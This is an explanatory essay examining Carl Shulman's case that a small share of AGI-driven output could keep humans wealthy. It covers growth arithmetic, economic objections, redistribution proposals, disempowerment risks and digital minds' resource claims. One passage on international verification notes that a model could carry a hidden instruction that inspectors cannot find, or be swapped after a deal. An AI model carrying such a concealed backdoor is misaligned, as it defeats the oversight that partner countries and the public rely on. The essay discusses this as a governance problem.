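# Carl Shulman's argument that a tiny share of AI-era wealth could keep humans wealthy

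## What did Shulman argue, and does the arithmetic work?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher, trained in philosophy and law, who studies how advanced AI could change the economy and the balance of power. For several years he has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work capable humans do, could enlarge the economy so much that a tiny part of its output would make every living person rich. He thinks people could secure this outcome under the right arrangements, but he does not predict that it will happen by itself.

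Shulman has made the argument in one paper and two long interviews. He wrote the paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), with the philosopher Nick Bostrom when both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It is about how humans could live beside digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have experiences, desires or interests that matter morally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* largely assumes enormous growth and cites earlier work for it. Shulman explained the mechanism behind that growth in June 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* what would follow human-level AI. Most of the numbers come from a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, titled *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

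Put as a list of premises, which Shulman himself never quite does, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems and robots become able to do the jobs humans do, more cheaply, so the number of human workers stops limiting production.
2. Output then grows until natural resources limit it: sunlight, minerals, the amount of heat the Earth can shed.
3. What a person needs for a very comfortable life grows much less than output does.
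4. So a small human share, meaning the fraction of total output or resources that goes to biological humans, is enough to keep everyone rich.

The first premise explains why the argument is about shares of wealth, even though most people now live on wages. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people keep building digital minds as long as doing so is profitable, wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive.

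The figures 0.01% and 1% both come up in discussions of this argument, but neither is Shulman's estimate of what humans need. The 0.01% comes from the 2020 paper, where he and Bostrom compare three ways of splitting all resources and, as an illustration, give humans that share in one of them. The 1% comes from Wiblin, who said in a 2024 interview with Shulman that redistributing 1% of world GDP fairly evenly might let everyone live in luxury. Shulman said in the interview that "You need only a very little", but he was talking about wealth, mainly natural resources, including distant galaxies. The two percentages describe very different quantities, since the 1% is a share of one year's output and the 0.01% is a share of all resources within reach.

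### Why output would grow so much

In the growth models economists normally use, labour is roughly fixed. Investors add factories and tools until there are too few people to work them, and then the next machine earns too little to be worth buying. Shulman argues that AGI would make labour something investors can buy too. Factories would make robots and chips to run more factories, and the pace of growth would depend on how long this system takes to double in size.

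His estimates of that time start from prices. In 2024 an Nvidia H100, an AI chip, cost about $30,000, which a professional paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. Shulman thinks the chip has close to the computing power of a human brain, though less memory. With good enough software, an industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in under a year. The best-placed solar panels take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them.

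These figures make the case look somewhat stronger than it is, as Shulman admits. A company that wants to double its output within a year has to pay for its new factories out of that year's production, instead of spreading the cost over a decade, as it normally would. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of around $70 billion. Shulman expects better technology and the end of wage costs to outweigh this, and he estimates doubling times of months. To show that physics allows growth this fast, he points out that some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double in half a day.

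In the 2023 interview, Shulman told Patel where the first robots could come from. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and he said the same tonnage of machinery would amount to about a billion human-sized robots a year. Until those robots existed, he said, AI systems could direct human workers through headsets to do physical work.

A separate feedback loop runs through AI research. Shulman cites a period in which computing power per dollar rose a millionfold while the research workforce improving it grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of output for a little over four doublings of effort. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power would add more researchers than the next doubling required, and progress would speed up until something else limited it.

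### The energy estimate

In 2024, Shulman estimated how much power each person could have if civilisation captured 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, which totals about 2 × 10^17 watts. Shared among everyone alive, he says, the captured power would be enough for a million watts each, compared with the thousands of watts that people use on average today. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a human body on about 100. If machines become as efficient as biology, each person's million watts could power either the computing work of 50,000 human brains or 10,000 human-sized robots.

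He then estimates what this thinking is worth. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, and at that rate an AI working all 8,760 hours of the year would do $876,000 of work. Fifty thousand such minds would do about $44 billion of work a year for each human being. Shulman says "more than $50 billony" because he rounds the $876,000 up to nearly a million. This doesn't undermine his estimate, because he had also rounded the energy down. Dividing 5% of the sunlight among 8 billion people gives 1.25 million watts each, which brings the total to about $55 billion.

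The weakest assumption is the 20 watts, which requires computers to be as energy-efficient as brains. Even if a human-level mind always needed 1,000 watts, fifty times as much, the budget would still power a thousand of them per person and yield almost $900 million of labour a year at today's wages.

Capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight would mean covering at least a tenth, and perhaps a quarter, of the planet's surface with solar panels at the 40 to 50% efficiency Shulman hopes they will reach. He notes that most sunlight falls on oceans and Antarctica, that nuclear plants could supply the energy until waste heat became the problem, and that a rich society could choose to leave the seas alone and move its heavy computing into space. By his figures, the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy and capacity to shed heat. That is roughly the Sun's entire output, so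 the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

### How small can the share be?

Neither Shulman nor Wiblin works out how much growth a given share requires. Suppose humans receive a share *s* of total output, which grows *G*-fold while the human population stays the same. Average human income is then *s* × *G* times today's output per head. It matches today's average when *G* = 1/*s* and exceeds it only if *G* is larger. A 1% share needs 100-fold growth to break even, which takes 6.6 doublings. A 0.01% share needs 10,000-fold growth, or 13.3 doublings. If the economy grew a thousandfold and then stopped, people living on 0.01% of it would have a tenth of today's average.

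Applied to Shulman's Earth-only budget, the shares look like this.

| Human share | Growth needed to break even | Energy per person | Human brain equivalents per person | Their yearly labour at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1,000,000 watts | 50,000 | $44 billion |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10,000 watts | 500 | $440 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 100 watts | 5 | $4.4 million |

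The income and energy figures in the bottom row seem to conflict. An income of $4.4 million a year would make someone rich, but 100 watts is far less than people use now. It covers what a human body burns at rest and at work, with nothing left for heating, transport or growing food. Both figures describe the same five minds. The dollar figure values them at what top professionals charge today, when such people are scarce, but they would no longer be scarce in a world with 50,000 of them per person. Shulman makes this point himself. If energy becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful and thinking becomes millions of times more plentiful, the price of a lawyer's hour measured in slices of toast has to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more. The owner of five tireless lawyers could not sell their time for $4.4 million worth of toast, or of anything else that takes energy and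 materials to make.

So the $44 billion is a fair measure of how much thinking the Earth could support, but a poor measure of income. The energy column is a safer guide to material comfort. Someone who uses 2,000 watts today would need 0.2% of the Earth's energy budget to keep using that much. Wiblin's 1% is five times that share, while the 0.01% is only a twentieth of it.

There are two ways to close the gap. One is to get twenty times as much comfort out of each watt, which is conceivable with much better technology but is an extra assumption. The other is to use energy from beyond the Earth. A twentyfold larger energy budget would take about a hundred-millionth of what Shulman says the rest of the solar system offers. If civilisation used all of that energy, a trillionth of it would give everyone today's 2,000 watts. Shulman and Bostrom wrote of "astronomical wealth" when they chose their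 0.01%, so they were presumably counting resources beyond the Earth. But anyone who quotes the figure is also relying on industry in space, and on humans owning some of the proceeds.

### What a small share would not buy

Economic growth doesn't increase the supply of everything. Land on Earth is the obvious example, since robot labour can't add to it except by reclaiming it from the sea. Shulman expects people to spend heavily on housing as they get richer, but whether a small share of wealth buys a good house in a good place depends on who else is bidding. If the owners of the other 99.99% also want the coast of California, they will outbid humans. They may not want it, because computers run just as well in orbit, where sunlight is more abundant. The third premise implicitly depends on something like this being true.

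Relative standing is even scarcer. Shulman and Bostrom themselves call the pleasure people take in status, or in power over others, "structurally scarce", since one person can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Equal shares would make everyone comfortable without putting anyone ahead of others.

Shulman thinks that once people have all they can personally use, wealth mainly matters because it gives them a say in what becomes of the world, such as how much wilderness survives, how many descendants there are, and what fills the distant galaxies. People in a group with 0.01% of the resources could be richer than any billionaire is now, but they would have very little say of that kind unless they also held votes or legal rights.

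### The bottleneck objection

Most economists who reject this picture dispute the second premise. Their main argument rests on the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive than others, their prices fall, and spending shifts to whatever has not improved. Farming once made up most of the economy and now makes up very little, so another leap in farm productivity would add little to total output. Likewise, if half of all work were automated, that half should become cheap, and the other half should limit how fast the economy grows.

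Shulman first replies that many versions of the objection don't address the scenario he describes. Economists tell him that even with unlimited research, a firm would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. He answers that humans learn to do those jobs, and AGI by definition can do what capable humans do. He gives much the same answer to the claim that robots will never be dexterous enough. This is fair, but it makes the whole argument depend on the first premise.

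Some things would remain scarce even so. There is only one original *Mona Lisa*, and some people may always want a human waiter or nanny. Shulman doubts that such tastes could hold back a whole economy. People on equal incomes would have to work about an hour for every hour of human service they bought. He does not think most parents would spend their days minding other people's children so that a human could mind theirs instead of a far better robot. He takes more seriously the possibility that some processes can't be sped up. A pregnancy lasts nine months however many doctors attend it, and some experiments may be just as hard to hurry. He has looked for a process like this that would stop fast growth and says he has not found a good candidate.

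He also has an argument from arithmetic. Suppose the stubborn sector starts at 1% of the economy and swells to 99%, while everything else grows a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. Total consumption, he says, must then have risen a hundredfold or more. A textbook formula bears him out, on an assumption he does not spell out. Let the automated 99% grow *x*-fold and the stubborn 1% not at all, and suppose people are fairly unwilling to swap one for the other. (In economists' terms the elasticity of substitution is one half: when the scarce good's relative price rises by 1%, people cut their relative use of it by half a percent.) Total output then grows by a factor of

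1 / (0.99/*x* + 0.01)

For *x* = 10,000 this comes to 99, and the stubborn sector takes 99% of spending, which is almost exactly Shulman's example. But however large *x* becomes, output never grows more than 100-fold, or tenfold if the stubborn sector starts at 10% of the economy. At the 100-fold ceiling, a 1% share would just give people today's average income, and a 0.01% share would give them a hundredth of it. If people are more willing to substitute, the ceiling is higher. It reaches 10,000-fold at an elasticity of two-thirds and disappears at an elasticity of one or more.

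The argument seems to depend mainly on how much the economy grows. It could grow explosively and still not grow enough for the smallest shares to keep people wealthy. Shulman cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which he summarizes as finding that total output rises by some orders of magnitude unless one assumes implausible parameter values. Two orders of magnitude would be enough for Wiblin's figure, but the 2020 paper's figure requires four.

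If only people can do the task that resists automation, then people own the scarce input and their wages rise with everything else, so they would not be living on a tiny share. The bottleneck would be bad for humans if it were something they neither supply nor own, such as a mineral or land.

### Where the growth premise stands in late 2026

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel told Shulman in 2023 that economists expect bottlenecks and that interest rates show no sign of a coming boom. Shulman agreed that his views were contrarian and that they implied markets had mispriced AI. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that a transition of roughly this kind would more likely than not have clearly begun within 20 years. He also said that the vast majority of economists give very low odds even to a rise in growth as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

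There is now some evidence for the research loop. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind, however, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded less sure of that by the end of November, when The News International quoted him calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor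 in recent gains. A doubled pace at one company is what the early part of Shulman's story would look like, but it is little evidence about factories and robots, which the second premise also depends on.

World output is not growing unusually fast. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, a rate that ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) calls "still sluggish". Hou Xintong (2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, reports that the Fund thinks AI has so far mainly added to demand, through spending on hardware and data centres, and considers it an open question whether higher productivity will follow. At 3.1% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, 150 years to grow 100-fold and 300 years to grow 10,000-fold. At 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it would grow 100-fold in about 18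 years and 10,000-fold in about 35.

Shulman would not treat the 3.1% as evidence against his argument. He explains slow growth so far by saying that computers could do only a small part of the economy's tasks, and that until recently all the world's chips together did little computing compared with 8 billion brains. That is reasonable, but it means that growth statistics cannot test the premise until quite late. He mentions a ratio that should change sooner. Historically, each doubling of the world's computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, and he expects that ratio to rise towards one, or past it, as AI takes over more kinds of work.

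## Why would governments or owners go on paying people who no longer work?

If AI systems obey the law and own nothing, humans collectively own everything those systems produce, but a few people might own nearly all of it. Once wages were gone, most people would depend on governments or owners to give them a share of the output.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he isn't worried about people losing their income when they stop working, provided that citizens keep some political influence or their rulers stay willing to spend a modest part of the wealth on them. Governments already tax and spend a large share of GDP, about half in some places. If they kept doing so while the economy grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold, he says, people would on average be hundreds of times richer than today without earning anything. That estimate is slightly high, because half of an economy a hundred times larger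 is 50 times today's output per head, and government budgets also pay for roads, armies and interest on debt. But even a state that handed out only a tenth of its output would, after hundredfold growth, give each citizen ten times today's output per head.

### Why voters might ask for more

Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now, because the main economic argument against it would lose its force. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and building, which leaves less to share out. Once natural resources are the limit on growth, a government could raise money by auctioning rights to them instead, including the right to release heat. Charging the market price for these rights would discourage very little, since the price doesn't change how much sunlight there is, for example. Shulman imagines a typical person who could earn $500,000 a year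 in wages, or receive $100 million a year if the country shared out its natural-resource income. He thinks voters in a democracy would choose to share the income by a wide margin.

A payment of $100 million is more than a thousand times today's American output per head, so the example belongs to a late stage of growth. Before then, resource auctions might raise much less. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, excluding city land, which is valuable because of the people nearby. A tax on resources can't raise more than that share, because nobody would want to own a field that cost more in tax than it could earn in rent. Patel and Trammell expect the share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long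 time.

That 5% ceiling is a serious problem for anyone who wants equality, but it matters much less for Shulman's claim. If the world's governments collected the full 5% and divided it equally among everyone alive, each person would receive today's average income once output had grown 20-fold, and 50 times as much once it had grown 1,000-fold.

### Rulers who need nobody

Voters can insist on their share only while their votes count. Wiblin asked Shulman why people would keep any political power once robots did the fighting and the work. In dictatorships, Shulman answered, the ruler now needs people to staff the army and the police, run the factories and pay taxes, and this limits how badly he can treat them. Without those needs, their treatment would depend mainly on what the ruler wanted, and Shulman mentions murder and torture as well as lost income. He compares this to oil wealth, which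 Norway and Alaska share fairly broadly, while in other countries a narrow elite steals much of it and hides it in secret bank accounts.

Automation could also make a bad arrangement permanent. Robot police might obey only the president, or they might also answer to a parliament or a wider electorate. Whoever set up the chain of command could make it very hard to change, since no officer could refuse an order. Shulman thinks military power could pass from people to machines within one election cycle.

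So he wants countries to settle the rules early. They could require a supermajority to approve how the most advanced AI systems are trained, including whom they obey, so that opposition parties would have to agree. Legislatures could fix what developers may program into such systems, and supreme courts could have immediate jurisdiction over disputes. For people already living under a callous ruler, he suggests emigration. A regime that has no use for its people loses little by letting them go, and other countries would be rich enough to take them. Emigration looks like the weaker protection, because the newcomers would have no work to offer their new country either, and each one would reduce everyone else's share of its resource income.

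Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think democracies face much the same danger. They argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need them. Governments built schools to get skilled workers and capable soldiers, and they listened to taxpayers because they wanted the taxes. People notice elections but overlook this dependence, because no one has seen a society without it. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens flourished. With automated surveillance and police, it could stop protests before they grew. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand them well enough to object.

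On this view, redistribution could make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government no longer has to keep its citizens' cooperation once it stops needing their taxes, and that citizens who live on its payments have to keep its goodwill. This is a weakness in Shulman's simple case, which assumes that states that don't need their taxpayers would redistribute at the same rates as states that do.

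The best evidence on either side comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that became more independent of their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its institutions survived the money, which supports Shulman's advice to settle the rules first. Norway still needs its people, though, since most of them work and pay taxes, and no country has yet had to govern a population it had no use for.

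Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that people can have real power through their ability to destroy things, even when nobody needs them to produce anything. They compare this to how some people started going to the gym when the physical work that had kept them fit disappeared. A commenter under their essay, who writes as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that bioweapons mostly endanger humans, so they would be a poor threat against a state that ran on machines. The commenter added that a state that did feel threatened would have a reason to keep its population small and closely controlled. That seems right. People can decide for themselves to exercise, but those losing power would need the consent of those gaining it to keep any.

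Even so, Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might stay wealthy. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay wealthy through investments, benefits or a basic income but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. Shulman's claim about living standards could hold under relative disempowerment, but he should worry that people who had lost their influence could do little to prevent absolute disempowerment.

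### Who gets the oceans and space?

Countries would also start with very unequal amounts of land per person. By Shulman's figures, Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters. Countries also share the Earth's limited capacity to shed heat, much as they share the climate. Governments could cap the total heat and give each country a quota based on its population, its past economic contribution or a mix of the two. If countries could trade their quotas, a populous country with no AI companies would have something valuable to sell. Governments could divide up the resources of space in a similar way.

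The international system does not yet allocate the resources of the oceans and space. Shulman fears that a country far ahead in AI would occupy them, which it could do without invading anyone. He argues that other countries should therefore get assurances now, preferably treaties, while the leader still depends on their help. His example is the Netherlands, whose industry makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. American export controls also work much better with Dutch cooperation. But American companies, under American law, build the leading AI models. Shulman thinks the Dutch should ask for a guaranteed share of the benefits, build enough expertise of their own to check how those models would behave, and perhaps send staff to the data centres.

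Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from swapping the model afterwards. Shulman conceded that preventing this might be very difficult. Inspectors may never be able to find a hidden instruction in a finished model, just as intelligence agencies fail to find every flaw in Windows. They could instead monitor the code and data used to train it, or each country could train its own copy from a shared recipe, though that would spread dangerous capabilities more widely. He also hopes that AI systems would report attempts to steal or reprogram them.

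Very few countries have an asset like Dutch lithography to bargain with. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries now catch up by importing machines and know-how that make their underused labour more productive. Full automation would stop them catching up this way, and incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Foreigners also own much of the developing world's natural wealth, including about half of South Africa's. Without a new treaty, a person in a poor country might therefore have almost no claim on the new wealth.

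### Would a few owners end up with everything?

Trammell and Patel's main argument is about inequality. The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital, such as hammers, is worth less when there aren't enough workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more of it, returns fell and wages rose. They argue that once robots can do the work, more capital no longer needs more workers, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

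Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the figure for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate and suffered no shocks. But people save at different rates, and large investors tend to earn higher returns, so inequality would keep growing. They think the only real way to stop this is a steep, progressive tax on capital.

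The tax would have to be worldwide, because factories run by robots could go anywhere, including the open sea. Fast growth would also make it easier to leave a high-tax country. An investor might start with equal amounts in two countries and put all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take no more than a year. A country that attracted enough capital might soon outgrow all the countries trying to punish it for its low taxes.

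The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that workers' share of income falls to zero only in an extreme case, where either machines perfectly substitute for people in every task or capital keeps earning enough to justify building more, however much already exists. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% annual return, new machines must always earn at least 33% of their price a year to justify building them.

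Albrecht also thinks taxing capital would hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. Under a 50% tax, an investment has to earn 10% before tax, so savers fund fewer machines until scarcity raises the return to 10%. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, since savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

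Both points are strongest while wages still matter. In Shulman's scenario, workers would eventually have little in wages for a capital tax to reduce, though the tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept. Shulman also expects robots to pay for themselves in under a year, so at first they would return far more than Albrecht's 33%. Returns should fall below that only when land, energy or something else runs short, which is also when Shulman expects growth to stop. The income would then go largely to whoever owned the scarce resources. Albrecht mentions land as something else to tax, which is close to Shulman's auctions. The two disagree mainly about the decades before resources run short, when machines are replacing workers but resource income is still small.

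Extreme inequality would not necessarily make people poor. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 30% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 27% and 15% a year. After 30 years the first has about 20 times as much as the second, but the second still has 66 times as much as at the start. People who start with nothing are in danger because they have no investments to grow. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and a cheap house, which is often the main thing poorer families own, is unlikely to gain much value from automation.

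Even a small tax would be enough for people without capital. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in the simplest model of an automated economy. The tax would let everyone share in the growth, though it would not stop capital from concentrating. Their argument therefore does not refute Shulman's arithmetic, but the concentration they describe would make the payments less secure, because a few people who owned almost everything could use their wealth to get the tax repealed.

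### Can ordinary people buy a stake?

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow partly because AI companies make their fastest gains while still private. They complain that an American can't hold xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, directly in a retirement account, while the sultan of Oman can invest in it. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

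Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026 is a partial test of this. The company sold shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). They closed that day at $97.17, a 17% gain for anyone who bought at the offer price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which called Anthropic the first major AI lab to list publicly. But private investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Stake's *Anthropic IPO*, so its value had risen 24-fold in 20 months. The gain on each share was smaller, because part of that rise was new money from investors.

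Small investors did get shares at the offer price, but less than a fifth of the offering, according to the final prospectus cited in Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. That is at most about 1% of the company. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied got nothing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). Trammell and Patel were right that outsiders would miss the fastest rise in value, but anyone with a brokerage account can now buy the stock. A listing still doesn't help people who have no money to invest, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

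### Giving everyone shares

Two proposals from 2026 would give those people a stake without asking them to buy it. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 for everyone in America. If the fund grew a hundredfold and still paid 5%, each person would get about $100,000 a year at today's prices.

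A tax on shares that already exist avoids much of Albrecht's objection, because their owners have already built the companies. But the bill would also apply to any company that later reached $200 million in annual AI sales, as Newsday reported. Founders would know that they would lose half of the stock if their company reached that threshold, so the bill would be a lasting tax on investment in new companies.

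Sanders would put the shares under a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission could use the fund's votes to block company decisions. This would give the public some control over AI companies as well as an income from them. It would also make the public depend on the state for both, which is the kind of dependence Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

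In April, OpenAI suggested something less drastic, a "Public Wealth Fund" for every citizen, including those with no investments, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects that would test and develop them.

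Sanders' dividend and a national fund of the kind OpenAI proposes would both leave out people outside America. Most people live in countries with no leading AI company to tax.

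## How could resources be divided between humans and digital minds?

Shulman's resource auctions and Sanders' fund would both share the proceeds of AI among humans and treat the AI systems as property. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this is "a scary default to have". He thinks there will probably be vast numbers of AIs that are smarter than people, have desires, and lead lives that can go well or badly. If so, they might have claims of their own on the wealth they produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue in their 2020 paper that, on principles most people accept, some digital minds could have stronger claims than humans.

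### The utility monster

The problem goes back to the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 attacked utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice people make than they lose, so a utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population, which is easy to imagine, gives the same result.

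Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like Nozick's utility monster, a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They consider the name "monster" insulting and call such a being a super-beneficiary.

People who reject utilitarianism also face the problem. Most of them think that nobody has to give their own property to whoever would enjoy it most. But this doesn't cover state aid or resources that nobody owns yet, and greater need usually gives someone a stronger claim to those. This complicates Shulman's proposal that governments pay for the human share largely out of natural-resource income.

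The paper lists nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being out of resources. The first is that anyone with spare hardware can copy a program exactly, so a digital population could outnumber humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime. Digital minds may also take fewer resources to sustain. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

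Digital minds could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than people, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Extra speed takes extra hardware, roughly in proportion at first, so thinking faster doesn't make each year of experience cheaper. But it greatly increases how much a single individual can use. A digital mind with a thousand times your income could live through close to a thousand times as much experience as you this year, which a human with that income could not.

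Digital minds could also be engineered to feel more pleasure than humans do. Evolution gave humans boredom and tolerance, which reduce enjoyment over time. It may also have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could leave out boredom and make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. The remaining routes to greater well-being are preferences that are very easy to satisfy, unusually strong preferences, superhuman amounts of goods such as friendship or achievement, and minds of whatever size yields the most well-being for the resources it uses.

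David Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, notes that the paper offers little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. An AI that needed 1,000 watts to think like a human would use ten times the power of a human body, although the human also needs farmland, heating and transport. Mathers also suspects that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That would be a poor life if, as some philosophers think, a good life needs a balance of different goods.

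### Stronger claims, or just more of them?

Mathers' main objection is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate efficiency with population size. They define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently an individual turns resources into its own well-being, but then offer fast copying as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. A trillion minds no more efficient than humans wouldn't be super-beneficiaries, because they would produce more well-being than 10 billion humans by using more resources. Mathers allows that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong part of the paper.

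The objection is correct, and it separates two problems that need different solutions. If digital minds were numerous but no more efficient than humans, a utilitarian would have no reason to move resources from humans to AIs. But if a trillion AIs joined 10 billion humans, equal shares would leave the humans with only 1% of the total. If there were only a few AIs, each a thousand times as efficient as a human, equal shares would barely affect humans, but a utilitarian would want to give the AIs everything.

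Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction. Utility monsters are a problem for ethical systems that add up benefits. For systems built on individual rights, the bigger problem is what he calls "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can split and merge at will, because rights require stable, countable individuals. The two problems can also combine. Some philosophers hold that if a person is going to split in two, two people have been sharing one body all along. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, point out that this view gives utilitarians a new utility monster, because an AI that was going to copy itself a thousand times would already count as a thousand people, and each of its pleasures would count a thousand times.

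Copying is also likely to become a problem sooner. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked how much digital welfare would come, ten years after the first digital mind, from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Many respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, and some saw little commercial reason to try. Neither doubt applies to copying, because it is easy and companies would do it for profit.

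### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They rate C as about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, who simply adds up everyone's well-being. This assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. If twice the resources support twice as many happy minds, giving up a ten-thousandth of the resources reduces the value by a ten-thousandth.

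For ordinary human interests, they suggest that C may be "90+%" as desirable as A. This requires nearly the opposite assumption, that extra resources soon stop doing people much good. Mathers complains that the paper never spells this out, and the 90% figure depends on how quickly the benefits diminish. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to a person's well-being, which is a common way to model diminishing returns. With all the energy Shulman attributes to the solar system, policy A would give everyone about a trillion times what they use now, or twelve tenfold increases. Policy C would give them eight, making it two-thirds as good as A, measured from where people are today. For C to reach 90%, the benefit to humans would have to level off almost completely, or the total would have to be far larger than the solar system's energy.

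But it might not level off. Mathers points out that Bostrom himself suggested in an earlier paper that people might discover new and expensive ways to be very happy. Humans might also turn themselves into software. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that people who did this could think orders of magnitude faster, and they could then use as much hardware as any other digital mind.

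Suppose people who care only about humans rate A at 100, C at 90 and B at zero. They should agree in advance to a guaranteed C rather than gamble between A and B, unless they are more than 90% sure of getting A. This case for agreeing on C holds even if they rate it lower. At 67, they should still prefer it to an even gamble. Total utilitarians should take C unless they are more than 99.99% sure of getting B.

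Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for making such a deal. Someone unsure which moral view is right can use C to limit the damage from choosing wrongly. A society whose members disagree can give each side most of what it wants, and rivals who might otherwise fight can avoid risking everything. The argument from moral uncertainty is less secure than the others, because someone who thinks B is probably wrong, but would be enormously valuable if right, might still choose B. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility but find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

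In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman consider shares both smaller and larger than the 0.01% in C. They say there is a plausible case for giving everyone at least a quadrillionth of all the resources within reach. For 8 billion people, that minimum comes to 0.0008% in total, less than a tenth of the share in C. They see a weaker case for letting existing humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is a thousand times the share in C.

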